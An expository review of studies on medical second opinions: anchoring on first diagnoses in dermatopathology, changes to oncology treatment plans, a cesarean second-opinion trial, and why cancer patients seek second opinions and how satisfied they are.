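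In The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, Elmore gave a social reason for the effect. Clinicians had told her that they are more likely to want to support a colleague whose diagnosis they know. The colleague in the trial was anonymous, so this pressure could be stronger in a hospital, where doctors work together. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that the researchers thought they might have underestimated the effect, partly because readers could have kept notes from the first round. Kerr suggested that the effect was large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. If so, it would be smaller for routine slides, though doctors have less need of a second opinion on those.

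An earlier opinion can also affect the choice of treatment. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, gave 172 orthopedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel a questionnaire about eight hypothetical patients. Some of the doctors in each specialty learned what another doctor had recommended. Surgeons who knew that a colleague had suggested an intervention had 1.44 times the odds of choosing more interventionist treatment, compared with surgeons who did not know. The effect was clear in four of the eight scenarios.

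For the neurologists, the odds were 1.09 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but their results are also compatible with an effect as large as the surgeons'. Experience made no difference in either specialty. The questionnaire had no reference standard, so it can't show whether the surgeons who followed their colleague chose worse treatment. Doctors may also behave differently with real patients.

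### Better readers or more readers

Blinding matters less if the second reader isn't very good. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, used the blinded readings of the 187 pathologists to calculate what every possible trio would have concluded about each slide, counting the third reader's view only when the first two disagreed. They compared dermatopathologists with general pathologists, who had no specialist qualification in skin.

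| First reader | Second and third readers | Diagnoses that differ from the panel's |
|---|---|---|
| General pathologist | None | 52.8% |
| General pathologist | General pathologists | 50.1% |
| General pathologist | Dermatopathologists | 40.7% |
| Dermatopathologist | None | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologists | 36.7% |

When a general pathologist read the slide first, adding two more general pathologists reduced the error rate by less than three percentage points, while adding two dermatopathologists reduced it by about twelve. A single dermatopathologist did as well as a general pathologist backed up by two dermatopathologists. So if a patient's slide has gone to a general pathologist, it seems better to send it next to one dermatopathologist than to two more general pathologists.

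Similar readers add so little because they make many of the same mistakes. When every slide had a second opinion, the share of diagnoses more severe than the panel's fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, while the share that were too mild stayed at about 42%. A majority vote cancels mistakes that only one reader makes, but most of the readers made the same mild diagnoses. On class II slides, general pathologists were wrong 79.3% of the time alone and 78.0% of the time in trios. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to these slides because it requires voters who are right more often than not.

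Piepkorn and colleagues also tested rules for deciding which slides need a second opinion. Rereading every slide cut the error rate from 47.9% to 44.8%. Rereading only the 43.4% of slides for which the first pathologist wanted help cut it to 45.5%, which is most of the benefit for less than half the rereading. Rereading only the slides that the first pathologist had called melanoma did not lower the error rate. Under such a rule, nobody rechecks a melanoma that the first reader took for a mole, and later readers can overrule a first reader who was right. When the rule covered all initial diagnoses of invasive melanoma, errors on class IV slides rose from 57.2% to 61.8%. Laboratories often have such policies, so this result deserves more attention than it gets.

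The specialists' advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the panel consisted of dermatopathologists, who may share habits of judgment with other dermatopathologists. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* notes that on borderline growths, dermatopathologists lean toward thin melanoma and general surgical pathologists toward a mole, and suggests that the specialists' sensitivity may contribute to overdiagnosis. Some of the generalists' "errors" could then be disagreements about where to draw the line between a mole and a melanoma. Elder and colleagues (2018) concluded that difficult cases should go to more experienced pathologists, but that the effect on patients needs more research.

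### Whether to show the first opinion

Of the 151 dermatopathologists whom Kerr and colleagues surveyed, 85% preferred to receive the first diagnosis when giving a second opinion. As consultants, 77% would typically read it after looking at the slide but before finalizing their own diagnosis, and 11% would wait until they had finished.

There are some good arguments for showing the second pathologist the first diagnosis. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told MDedge that the first report may contain critical information, and that whether to read it should depend on the case. An earlier reader may have noticed a small area of abnormal cells that the next one would miss. In Kerr's study, readers who saw the first diagnosis were as accurate as those who didn't, so there is no good evidence that showing it lowers the accuracy of the combined result.

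But the laboratory could withhold the first pathologist's diagnosis and still pass on much of the useful information, such as the patient's history and a description of the growth. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* (2009), a panel that looked only at the tissue agreed completely on 36 of 99 cases, and on 51 once its members also had clinical information. This doesn't prove that they became more accurate, since shared information can mislead everyone at once, but it suggests that a reader can benefit from background without hearing a colleague's diagnosis.

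Blinding may be worth more in other fields. Kerr and colleagues cite a Dutch study of breast cancer screening in which two radiologists who read each mammogram blind detected a larger share of cancers than two who did not. This would be expected if one reader's suspicion is enough to trigger a further check, because a radiologist who drops a suspicion to match a colleague then removes the patient's only chance of that check. In Kerr's method a lone dissenter is usually outvoted, so a dissent preserved by blinding is less likely to change the result.

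As a compromise, Kerr and colleagues propose that the second doctor read the slide blind, then discuss it with the first doctor if they disagree. Elmore likewise told MDedge that consultants should examine the specimen without the first report "at least initially". Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, told The Medical Republic that he and his colleagues already look at the first opinion only after forming their own. He still wants to know the first opinion so that he can be clear about any difference that affects the patient's treatment.

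This order loses very little. A doctor who has read the slide blind can still read the first report afterwards, but a doctor who has read the report can't go back and give a blind opinion. The second doctor should write down a diagnosis before opening the report, because otherwise the 77% who consult it before finalizing could change their answer without anyone knowing. The treating doctor should see both original diagnoses as well as the agreed one, since the discussion can hide a dissent just as a non-blinded reading can. (A later section covers what happens when groups of doctors discuss a case.)

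None of these studies tested the compromise. The closest thing to evidence from routine practice comes from one of the German hospitals studied by Haggenmüller and colleagues, which requires two people to check every melanoma diagnosis. The expert panel disagreed with 5.7% of that hospital's diagnoses, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. However, the hospital also routinely stained suspicious tissue to make abnormal cells easier to identify, and often examined growths with a special microscope before removing them, so the second reader may explain only part of the difference.

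## Changed treatment plans and patients' outcomes

A panel of pathologists can judge whether a second reader classified a slide correctly, but not whether the patient lived longer or suffered less as a result. When a second opinion changes the treatment, the new plan may be better, worse or just different. Finding out requires comparing patients who got a second opinion with similar patients who didn't, which researchers have rarely done. In most studies, they instead ask experts to predict how each plan would turn out, or check the plans against clinical guidelines.

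### Predicted benefits at Memorial Sloan Kettering

Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, examined the records of 120 patients who sought a second opinion in 2018 at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer center in New York. All had a treatment plan from an outside doctor. None had started treatment, except that patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, could have had one cycle of drugs. For each type of cancer, two of the center's doctors compared the outside plan with the center's and judged whether the second opinion would be expected to affect the patient's prognosis or morbidity (the harm done by the disease and its treatment).

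| | Patients | Expected benefit | Better expected prognosis | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 30 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Head and neck cancer | 30 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 30 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Myeloma | 30 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 42 | 11 | 2 |

The doctors expected 42 patients (35%) to benefit, but only 11 (9%) to have a better prognosis. Most of the expected benefit came from gentler treatment. Among the 42, the second opinion removed surgery from the plan in 11 cases and reduced it in 10, but added it in four and extended it in two. Nine patients who had been due for treatment needed only observation. In five cases the new plan was harder on the patient at first but offered a better prognosis or less harm later.

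The center changed the diagnosis in only 13 of the 42 cases and changed just the treatment plan in the rest. In five of the 13, its doctors read the outside scans differently. In four myeloma cases, they reviewed the pathology, scans and laboratory results together. The other four changes required a physical examination or a new biopsy. Most of the diagnostic changes therefore depended on seeing the raw information, and a second doctor with only a summary of the scans would probably have missed them.

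Few of the original plans were clearly bad. In five cases, the outside doctor had departed from guidelines in a way the reviewers thought unhelpful or harmful. In the rest, specialists improved on a plan that was already acceptable. Only 27 of the 120 outside providers had a designation from the US National Cancer Institute, so the patients mostly moved to doctors with more specialized experience. As with the dermatopathologists, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from a separate judgment rather than a better-qualified one.

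All of these benefits are predictions, and the doctors who made them worked for the center whose advice they were judging. To limit this bias, the researchers replaced a four-level scale of change with a yes/no question and counted a change only if it was expected to affect prognosis or morbidity. They also excluded patients whose main second doctor had been a reviewer, and had the two reviewers first judge separately whether the treatment had changed in a way that mattered. The reviewers almost always agreed, with a kappa of 0.945, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

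These steps make exaggeration less likely, but they can't remove a shared point of view. Two reviewers from the same hospital may agree because they both prefer its way of treating a disease, as Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers also answered the questions about expected outcomes together, so the kappa doesn't measure agreement on those answers. In a stricter test, cancer specialists who worked elsewhere would have judged both plans without knowing where each came from.

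The benefit of the changed plans depends heavily on the prediction that none of the 42 patients would have a worse prognosis. Less surgery nearly always means less morbidity in the short term, but if it also lets the cancer return in a few patients, the benefit shrinks or disappears. The researchers told the reviewers to ignore what had happened to the patients after early 2018 and to imagine a typical patient instead. This is a reasonable way to judge a decision, since a patient can do well on a poor plan, but it makes the results depend on the reviewers' beliefs about the treatments, which the study didn't test.

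The direction of the changes counts in the center's favor. A hospital that treats cancer gains little financially from telling patients that they need no treatment, so it seems unlikely that the center recommended the nine switches to observation to win business.

Later accounts can present expected effects as observed ones. Mohammad Jahanzeb of Florida Atlantic University writes in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* that changes after second opinions "were shown to affect outcomes", particularly in advanced disease. He cites the Memorial Sloan Kettering study and the Dutch lung cancer study discussed earlier. The first predicted outcomes and the second counted discrepancies that could have a major impact, so neither showed an effect on patients' actual outcomes.

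### Does a second opinion usually mean less treatment?

*Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* (Heeg, Civil and colleagues, 2019) reviewed second opinions at the Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam. Among the 470 patients who had not yet been treated, 29% had a major discrepancy between their first and second opinions. The researchers defined a major discrepancy as one that most likely affected the treatment plan and prognosis. Doctors from the institute developed that definition and did not follow the patients to see whether their prognosis improved.

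Most of the major discrepancies were about treatment. The first hospital had proposed an initial treatment for 334 patients, and 76 of them received a different one. Of these, 59 had drug treatment before surgery when the first hospital had planned to operate first, and 17 had surgery first when it had planned to start with drugs. Other common changes were breast-conserving surgery instead of a mastectomy, and immediate reconstruction after a mastectomy. Such changes can matter a great deal to patients without affecting how long they live. Heeg and colleagues concluded that doctors need more consensus on when to use these treatments, which suggests that many of the discrepancies reflected different hospital practices rather than mistakes.

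In Amsterdam, 62% of the 470 patients stayed at the institute for all further treatment and another 20% for part of it. Patients whose two opinions differed were more likely to stay. This is unsurprising, since the hospital that proposes a treatment is often the one that can provide it. But it also means that a hospital giving second opinions can gain patients by recommending a different treatment, even if none of its doctors thinks of it that way.

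Second opinions don't always lead to the reduction in surgery seen at Memorial Sloan Kettering. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* includes an American survey of 238 men with prostate cancer and their urologists. Urologists recommended surgery to 71% of the men at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including men with low-risk disease, and offered fewer options the second time. One explanation is that the second doctor had the same incentives as the first, since urologists perform the operation. Another is that men who already leaned toward surgery were more likely to go to another surgeon. The survey can't separate the two.

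### Guidelines as the yardstick

National guidelines give researchers a standard that is independent of the second doctor, and two German studies used them to judge first opinions. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* (Schulmeyer, Beckmann and colleagues, 2023) studied 584 patients who contacted a cancer center in Erlangen through their health insurer's telephone line. The center's tumor board, a meeting of specialists from several fields, gave the second opinion, and experts checked whether the first opinion had followed the guidelines.

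The first opinion followed the guidelines and was complete for 54.5% of patients. It followed them but was incomplete for 13.2%, and went against them for 6.8%. For 12.8%, the experts could not assess the opinion, usually because information was missing, and for 11.5% no guideline existed. For the remaining 1.2%, the tumor type was outside the scope of the evaluation or missing from the records.

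Schulmeyer and colleagues conclude that without a second opinion, every patient outside the 54.5% would not have received a guideline-compliant recommendation, but their data don't support this. A patient whose cancer has no guideline can't get guideline-based advice from anyone, and a first opinion that nobody could assess may have been good. Jahanzeb's reading of the same study, that at least 20% of patients would have lacked a full guideline-based recommendation, fits the data better, since 13.2% and 6.8% add up to 20%.

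*Analysis of Oncological Second Opinions* (Lux, Wasner and colleagues, 2020), a smaller study that shares several authors with the larger one, found that 34.8% of first opinions for 164 patients with breast or gynecological cancer did not conform to the guidelines. This is about five times the 6.8% in the larger study, but much of the gap probably comes from definitions. If the larger study had counted incomplete opinions as departures and excluded those that the experts couldn't classify, its figure would have been 27% (117 of 435 patients).

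Lux and colleagues also report that the second opinion "optimized" the recommendation for 56.7% of patients. Even if that included all 34.8% whose first opinion broke the guidelines, at least 21.9% of patients had a recommendation that already followed the guidelines and that the second doctors still thought they could improve. For these patients, the evidence that the changes helped is again the second doctors' judgment rather than the guidelines.

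Guidelines have other limits as a measure of good advice. In the larger study, the experts scored only the first opinion and assumed that the tumor board's own advice complied. Both doctors are also supposed to consult the same guideline, so an error in it would affect both opinions. Checking against a guideline can catch a doctor who has overlooked an established treatment, but it can't show that the treatment is right for a particular patient.

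A better plan also helps only if the patient follows it. In *Improving quality of care for cancer patients through oncological second opinions*, Schulmeyer, Fasching and colleagues (2025) contacted the Erlangen patients again after three months and found out what 539 of them had done.

| First opinion | Patients | Fully followed the second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Followed guidelines, complete | 296 | 213 (72%) |
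| Followed guidelines, incomplete | 71 | 59 (83%) |
| Went against guidelines | 36 | 24 (67%) |
| Experts could not classify it | 136 | 105 (77%) |

About three-quarters of the patients followed the second opinion in full, and another 10% followed it in part. Patients whose first opinion went against the guidelines were no more likely to follow the second than other patients, although the differences in the table could be due to chance. If the tumor board's advice was sound, 24 patients moved from a plan that broke the guidelines to one that followed them, and 59 moved from an incomplete plan to a complete one. Those 83 patients are 14% of the original 584, a much smaller group than the "remaining patients" for whom the earlier paper claimed a benefit.

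The follow-up measured whether patients took the advice, not whether their health improved. Schulmeyer and colleagues point to other research that links treatment in line with guidelines to longer survival. That makes a benefit plausible, but patients who are healthy enough to have the full recommended treatment would tend to live longer in any case. (A later section covers tumor boards and survival.)

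Jahanzeb reviewed 60 publications from June 2004 to June 2024 on second opinions sought by cancer patients and found little research on long-term outcomes. He sorted them into surveys, reviews of patient records, interviews, policy evaluations, literature reviews, two longitudinal mixed-methods studies and one conceptual paper, with no category for randomized trials.

### Delay and extra tests

Waiting for another opinion can delay treatment, and everyone who asks for one bears that risk, including patients whose plan turns out to be fine. In one of the two cases of expected harm at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a colorectal patient put off treatment while the center completed its second opinion, and the tumor bled and the patient needed a transfusion. In the other, the center recommended a course of chemotherapy that its own reviewers considered inferior.

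The study found one serious delay in 120 cases, but it was better at detecting a sudden bleed than a slow loss of survival. If a wait of several weeks slightly reduces the chance of a cure, the effect won't be visible in any single patient's record, but it could still be large enough to matter. Suppose that the 11 patients with a better expected prognosis each gained ten percentage points in their chance of survival. The average gain across all 120 patients would be about 0.9 points (11 × 10 ÷ 120). A delay that lowered every patient's chance of survival by 0.9 points would cancel that gain, although many patients would still have had gentler treatment.

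None of these studies measured the harm from delaying treatment. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* warns that a late start to treatment could raise mortality, and Heeg and colleagues list delay as a possible disadvantage. The harm probably differs a great deal between cancers. Waiting a month may do no harm to a patient with a slow-growing tumor but a lot to one whose tumor has begun to bleed.

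According to *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, breast cancer patients with low incomes and those of African American or Latin American ethnicity had longer delays in treatment after a second opinion. Patients who can take time off work and travel to another hospital may get an opinion within days, so advice to "ask another doctor" can be riskier for poorer patients.

Second opinions also lead to more tests. In Amsterdam, 57% of the untreated patients had an MRI scan at the institute and 37% had at least one more biopsy. Discrepancies were more common among patients who had these tests. The tests may have revealed something new, or doctors may have ordered them for the most uncertain cases. In Erlangen, staff spent a median of 225 minutes on each second opinion, including 120 minutes registering the patient for the tumor board. The cost of this time is modest compared with that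 of cancer treatment, but most of the patients already had a first opinion that followed the guidelines.

### Second opinions required by rule

Requiring a second opinion reduces the selection bias that comes from studying only patients who ask for one. The requirement may also deter surgeons from proposing doubtful operations, because they know a colleague will check every proposal. Supporters of such rules have long claimed that it does.

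The American insurers' programs of the 1970s tested this in practice. McCarthy and Widmer published an early study in 1974, and a 1982 study examined how a compulsory program affected surgery rates among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* cites the 1982 study as evidence that second opinions may prevent unnecessary operations. Lindsey and Newhouse published a critique of the programs in 1990.

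Counting the operations that reviewers reject doesn't reliably measure what a mandatory second-opinion program achieves. Suppose reviewers reject 100 operations in a year, but 40 of those patients have the operation later anyway. The program has then prevented 60 operations. Suppose also that surgeons stopped proposing 80 doubtful operations because they expected a review. The program has then prevented 140, but the 80 don't appear in the reviewers' files. Correcting for both errors requires knowing how many operations there would have been without the program. Even then, a lower number of operations doesn't show whether patients were better off.

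### A randomized trial in maternity hospitals

The best evidence on both points comes from a cluster-randomized trial of cesarean sections in Latin America, which Althabe and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2004. They randomized whole hospitals rather than individual women because doctors would struggle to apply a hospital policy to some patients and not others.

London summarized the trial in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections*. The hospitals were in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico, and nearly all were public or nonprofit. Each had more than 1,000 deliveries a year and a cesarean rate of at least 15%. The researchers matched similar hospitals and randomly chose which would adopt the second opinion policy. Of the 36 hospitals, 34 completed the trial, 17 in each group, with a total of 149,276 deliveries.

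In the hospitals with the policy, a doctor who decided on a nonemergency cesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher status. The second doctor applied evidence-based guidelines and discussed the case with the first, who still made the final decision. The researchers measured how each hospital's results changed from the six months before the policy began to the six months after, then compared the changes between the two groups.

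The cesarean rate fell by 7.3% in the policy hospitals relative to the others. The policy hospitals had started at 26 cesareans per 100 deliveries, so this is about 19 fewer per 1,000. The fall was much smaller than the 25% that the researchers had set out to test, according to *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section* (Chapman, Nagle and colleagues, 2019). The p-value of 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, implies that the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about 14%.

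The effect came from cesareans that doctors decided on during labor, which fell by 13%, while planned cesareans rose by 2%. Reductions were largest for operations that doctors justified by the mother's health (29%), distress in the baby (22%) or slow labor (20%). The researchers estimated that the policy could prevent 22 cesareans for every 1,000 women in labor. However, the policy hospitals started with a higher rate of cesareans during labor than the comparison hospitals (17% against 15%), so they may have had more room to improve.

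Changes in stillbirths, newborn deaths, maternal deaths, and intensive care stays of more than a day for mothers or babies did not differ significantly between the two groups. Deaths are rare enough that the trial could have missed a small difference. But if the policy did no harm, avoiding the operation was a benefit. Chapman and colleagues list infections, bladder injuries and blood clots among the risks of a cesarean for the mother, and breathing problems among the risks for the baby when the operation isn't medically necessary.

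The second doctors supported the first doctor in 96% of cases, and the consultation changed the decision in only 2%, so about half of the objections had no effect. The high rate of agreement is consistent with the skin biopsy studies, since the second doctor knew the first doctor's decision before giving a view. The two also worked in the same hospital, and the second doctor had to voice any disagreement to a colleague in person.

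A 2% reversal rate can't explain a 7.3% fall in cesareans. Doctors obtained second opinions for 88% of nonemergency cesareans, so a hospital with 1,000 deliveries and 260 cesareans would get about 229 second opinions even if none of the cesareans were emergencies. Reversing 2% of those would prevent only four or five cesareans, compared with the trial's estimate of 19. If that estimate is right, most of the reduction came from cesareans that doctors stopped proposing.

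This suggests, but doesn't prove, that doctors propose less surgery when they expect a review. The true reduction may have been so small that it came entirely from second doctors overruling the first. The policy also came with guidelines, and doctors who discussed them with colleagues might have changed their practice even if they didn't feel monitored. In either case, a hospital that judged the policy by how often the second doctor overruled the first would have concluded that it was almost useless.

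The comparison may understate what a second opinion can do. Among women whose doctor had first scheduled a cesarean, about the same share in both groups heard or saw that their doctor had consulted another. Doctors in the comparison hospitals apparently asked colleagues for advice too, so the trial compared required second opinions with ordinary practice, which already included some. However, only 41% of doctors in the policy hospitals thought the policy would be feasible in private hospitals, compared with 87% for public ones. Chapman and colleagues searched for studies published through 2017, found no other eligible trial of a mandatory second opinion, and called for more.

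### Germany's right to a second opinion

Germany gave patients a right rather than imposing a duty on doctors. The right to a second opinion before a hysterectomy or tonsil operation is based on a 2015 law for people with statutory insurance, about 90% of the population. According to *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, many insurers also paid voluntarily for second opinions on other operations. The law bars the doctor who gives the second opinion from profiting financially from the patient. This addresses the problem in Amsterdam, where most patients were then treated at the hospital that gave the second opinion.

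The available follow-up data come from Medexo, a commercial service that works with several insurers, rather than from patients using the legal right to a second opinion. The study covered 1,414 patients between 2011 and 2016. Over 90% of the service's cases were orthopedic, so the study provides little evidence about hysterectomies or tonsil surgery. Specialists based their opinions on scans and records without meeting the patients. Patients received the opinion after an average of five days, much sooner than they could see a specialist with a full schedule.

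The specialists didn't confirm the first recommendation in 65% of the cases with data. The share was 82% for shoulders, 74% for knees and 68% for spines. Three months later, 60% of the patients who answered a question about their health said it had improved, 27% reported no change and 12% said it was worse.

These figures can't show that the second opinion helped. Only 369 of the 1,414 patients answered the question about their health, and those who were unhappy with the service may have been less likely to reply. People also tend to seek advice when their pain is at its worst, so many would have felt better three months later whatever they did. The study didn't compare these patients with a control group who had no second opinion, which the researchers describe as a limitation.

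It did compare the roughly 60% of patients who chose the treatment the second doctor recommended with those who chose something else, and the two groups did not differ in how satisfied they were with the result. Patients weren't assigned to a treatment at random, and each may have chosen what suited them best, so the second doctors' advice could still have been better on average. But if it had been much better for most patients, the people who followed it should have been noticeably more satisfied.

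## Cancer patients who seek reassurance or a preferred answer

Patients in the German program were about equally satisfied whether or not they took the second doctor's advice. Satisfaction is a poor measure of medical benefit partly because many patients want something other than a better treatment. Some hope to hear that the first doctor was right, and others hope to hear that the first doctor was wrong. Researchers have studied these hopes most closely in people with cancer.

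### Who asks, and why

Marij Hillen, a psychologist in Amsterdam, and colleagues published a review titled *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* in 2017, and Jahanzeb published another with the same title in 2026. The share of patients who had sought a second opinion ranged from 1% to 88% in the studies that Hillen and colleagues reviewed, and from 6.5% to 42% in the seven surveys that Jahanzeb lists.

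Much of this range probably comes from how researchers asked the question. The 6.5% is from a Sydney cancer center that counted second opinions at one point in a patient's care. Olver and colleagues' *Second opinions in medical oncology* reports that 16.1% of 355 Australian patients said they had ever sought one. Asking people what they would do gives much higher figures. According to Jahanzeb, 79% of patients at general hospitals in Japan said they would want a second opinion on a cancer diagnosis, but only 1.6% of more than 2.6 million Japanese cancer patients got one.

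Of the Australians who had not sought a second opinion, 88.7% said they were confident in their first doctor, and a quarter said they didn't have enough money. Patients with health insurance had twice the odds of seeking one as those without. Knowing that a team had discussed their treatment doesn't seem to discourage patients from asking. Olver and colleagues cite two studies in which it made no difference.

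Jahanzeb collected the reasons cancer patients gave for seeking a second opinion. The ranges are wide because each covers several surveys, and they add up to more than 100% because patients could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Confirmation or reassurance | 49–81% |
| Expert guidance, or the "best doctor" | 46–70% |
| More information | 24–75% |
| Poor or confusing information from the first doctor | 15–31% |
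| Distrust of the first doctor, or a poor relationship | 10–24% |
| Uncertainty or confusion about their situation | 7–16% |
| Access to a clinical trial | 3–10% |

Distrust is less common than a worried first doctor might expect, though it may be more common than some of these figures suggest. Olver and colleagues conclude that only 14.5% of their patients sought a second opinion because of "discomfort or distrust", but that figure covers distrust alone. A separate answer, that the patient wasn't comfortable with the first doctor, drew 16.4%. Some patients may have given both answers, so the share who gave at least one is between 16.4% and 31%. These figures are imprecise because only 57 patients had sought a second opinion.

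### Expecting a different answer

In *Reducing uncertainty* (2020), Lehmann, Smets and colleagues followed 70 patients who had an appointment for a second opinion at one of two Dutch referral centers. Most (87%) had advanced cancer. They filled in questionnaires before the appointment, just after it and two months later.

Before the appointment, 46 of the 70 patients (66%) expected an opinion that differed from the first. Afterwards, 56 of the 63 who replied said the second opinion was largely or completely the same as the first, and the second doctors agreed with that description in 92% of cases. Thirty-six of those 56 patients had expected a different opinion.

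Before the appointment, 46 of the 70 patients expected a different answer and 29 expected reassurance about the first opinion, so at least five expected both. Patients therefore don't divide neatly into those who want confirmation and those who want a different answer.

The high rate of agreement partly reflects how ill these patients were. Someone with advanced cancer may have few treatments left, so two competent doctors will often recommend the same one. Patients may also overlook differences that a reviewer would find in their records.

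The second opinion made patients less uncertain. Their average score on an uncertainty questionnaire fell by about half a point on a five-point scale. Half of the 63 patients became substantially less uncertain, while 8 became substantially more uncertain. Scores fell more among patients whose second doctor confirmed the first opinion, although only seven patients received a different opinion. Part of this difference may come from the questionnaire. After the appointment, Lehmann and colleagues added a question about whether the patient's doctors agreed, and patients with a confirming opinion would score as less uncertain on that question whatever else they felt.

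Anxiety changed less, dipping after the appointment and almost returning to its starting level two months later. The change just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so a small benefit is possible. A second doctor who agrees with the first can settle whether the plan is reasonable, but these patients were presumably more afraid of the cancer than of a mistake in the plan.

The appointment also gave some patients information that the first doctor could have given them. About a quarter of the patients said they had sought a second opinion because they needed to know more, but only about 5% of the 22 referring doctors who answered had recognized this. A longer conversation with the first doctor might have been enough for some of these patients.

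### Why satisfaction runs so high

Jahanzeb found that 79% to 94% of patients in Australian and German studies called their second opinions helpful and reassuring. In *Analysis of motives and patient satisfaction in oncological second opinions* (2020), Loehberg, Meyer and colleagues questioned 164 German patients with breast or gynecological cancer before the second opinion and again two months later. Almost 90% felt better informed, and the share satisfied with their doctors' communication rose from 62% to 92%.

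Patients were partly rating the second doctor's manner. In one study reviewed in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, 51% said the second doctor gave more information and answered their concerns better, and 41% said the second doctor was friendlier. A patient who has had some weeks to absorb a diagnosis may also be readier to listen, which makes the second doctor's task easier. Neurology patients in the same review rated their second consultation above the first, but two years later their satisfaction had fallen back to its earlier level.

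Jahanzeb describes a study of 69 patients in which those who returned to their original hospital were less satisfied than those who transferred to the hospital they had consulted. A hospital that wanted better ratings would therefore have some reason to keep the patients who came to it for advice.

### What a confirming opinion is worth

A patient who stops lying awake over whether to start chemotherapy benefits from a second opinion even if her treatment stays the same. But whether her reassurance is justified depends on how likely the second doctor would have been to object if the first plan had been wrong.

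Suppose first plans are right 90% of the time. A candid second doctor endorses 95% of right plans and 30% of wrong ones. An accommodating second doctor, who dislikes contradicting colleagues, endorses 98% of right plans and 80% of wrong ones. If each sees 1,000 patients, the results are as follows.

| | Right plans endorsed | Wrong plans endorsed | Share of endorsed plans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
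| Candid doctor | 855 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 96.6% |
| Accommodating doctor | 882 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 91.7% |

Each patient starts with a 1 in 10 chance of having the wrong plan. The candid doctor's agreement lowers that chance to about 1 in 30, while the accommodating doctor's agreement lowers it only to about 1 in 12. Patients hear the same words from both doctors and probably feel the same relief. The accommodating doctor reassures more patients, 962 compared with 885, so a hospital that judged its doctors by how reassured their patients felt would prefer the wrong one. A patient who only wants to hear that everything is fine has as much reason as anyone to choose the candid doctor.

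Lehmann and colleagues suggest that patients who want confirmation could do without a full appointment. Their own oncologist could telephone an independent specialist and pass on what the two doctors concluded. This would be cheaper and quicker, and it might reduce uncertainty just as well. But it looks like a much weaker check on the first doctor, because that doctor would both describe the case to the specialist and report the conclusion to the patient.

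### The doctors' own interests

Some evidence suggests that second doctors lean toward agreement. Hillen, Woei-A-Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Challenges Encountered by Dutch Oncologists*, interviewed 26 cancer and blood specialists who had given second opinions and whose own patients had asked for them. These are the doctors mentioned earlier who left out minor discrepancies to stay on good terms with colleagues. They kept their own judgment but reported only part of it, unlike the pathologists in the skin biopsy studies, who changed their judgment under the influence of a known first diagnosis.

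Leaving out a trivial difference may be kind to everyone, but the doctor who decides whether a difference is trivial is also the one who would find it awkward to mention. Two drugs that give the same survival may seem interchangeable to an oncologist, but not to a violinist if one of them can numb the fingers.

The Dutch doctors also told the interviewers that when they agreed with the first opinion, they felt constrained by the risk of taking away the patient's hope. Many patients with advanced cancer seek a second opinion to find out whether anything else can be done, and a doctor who thinks the answer is no may say so gently. If the first doctor was blunter, the patient could think the second was more optimistic even though both expected the same outcome.

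Doctors who give the first opinion have interests as well. Jarach reports in *Second opinions offend oncologists in two ways* that the interviewed doctors felt hurt when a patient they had worked hard for went elsewhere, or when the patient had not told them. One said he always offered to arrange a second opinion but sometimes added that it had "zero-point-zero value". He may have been sincere, and he may have been right about many of his patients, but doctors are poor judges of whether their own work needs checking. Others offered a second opinion themselves because they thought it earned them trust, and many felt that the relationship was stronger when the patient came back. The researchers interviewed only 26 doctors, too few to show how common each attitude is.

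Keeping the visit secret can also leave the second doctor without the patient's medical file. In the Netherlands, doctors transfer the file only if the patient asks, and one interviewed doctor complained that a colleague had judged his patient's case without it. Such an opinion is free of the first doctor's influence, but it is formed without the scans and test results.

In the American prostate cancer survey, 71% of the 95 men at initial consultations and 91% of the 143 at second opinions were advised to have surgery. These were different men, so the survey doesn't show that anyone's advice changed between doctors, though the difference suggests a pressure in the other direction, toward treatment. The second group may already have leaned toward surgery.

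A larger American survey gives some support to that explanation. ecancer reports that 40% of the men in it had obtained second opinions, and that overall this was not linked to whether they received definitive treatment, meaning treatment intended to cure. But men who sought a second opinion because they wanted more information or the best doctor, or because their family encouraged them, were more likely to have surgery. Those who sought one because they were dissatisfied with their first urologist were 51% less likely to receive definitive treatment than men who had no second opinion. The second doctors may have changed some minds, but many men seem to have found advice that matched what they already wanted.

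### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping is consulting advisers until one gives the answer the asker wanted. There is no good estimate of how common it is among cancer patients. Olver and colleagues raise the possibility of opinion shopping because second opinions in the prostate survey were not associated with definitive treatment. This is weak evidence, since the same result would appear if second opinions usually left the treatment plan unchanged.

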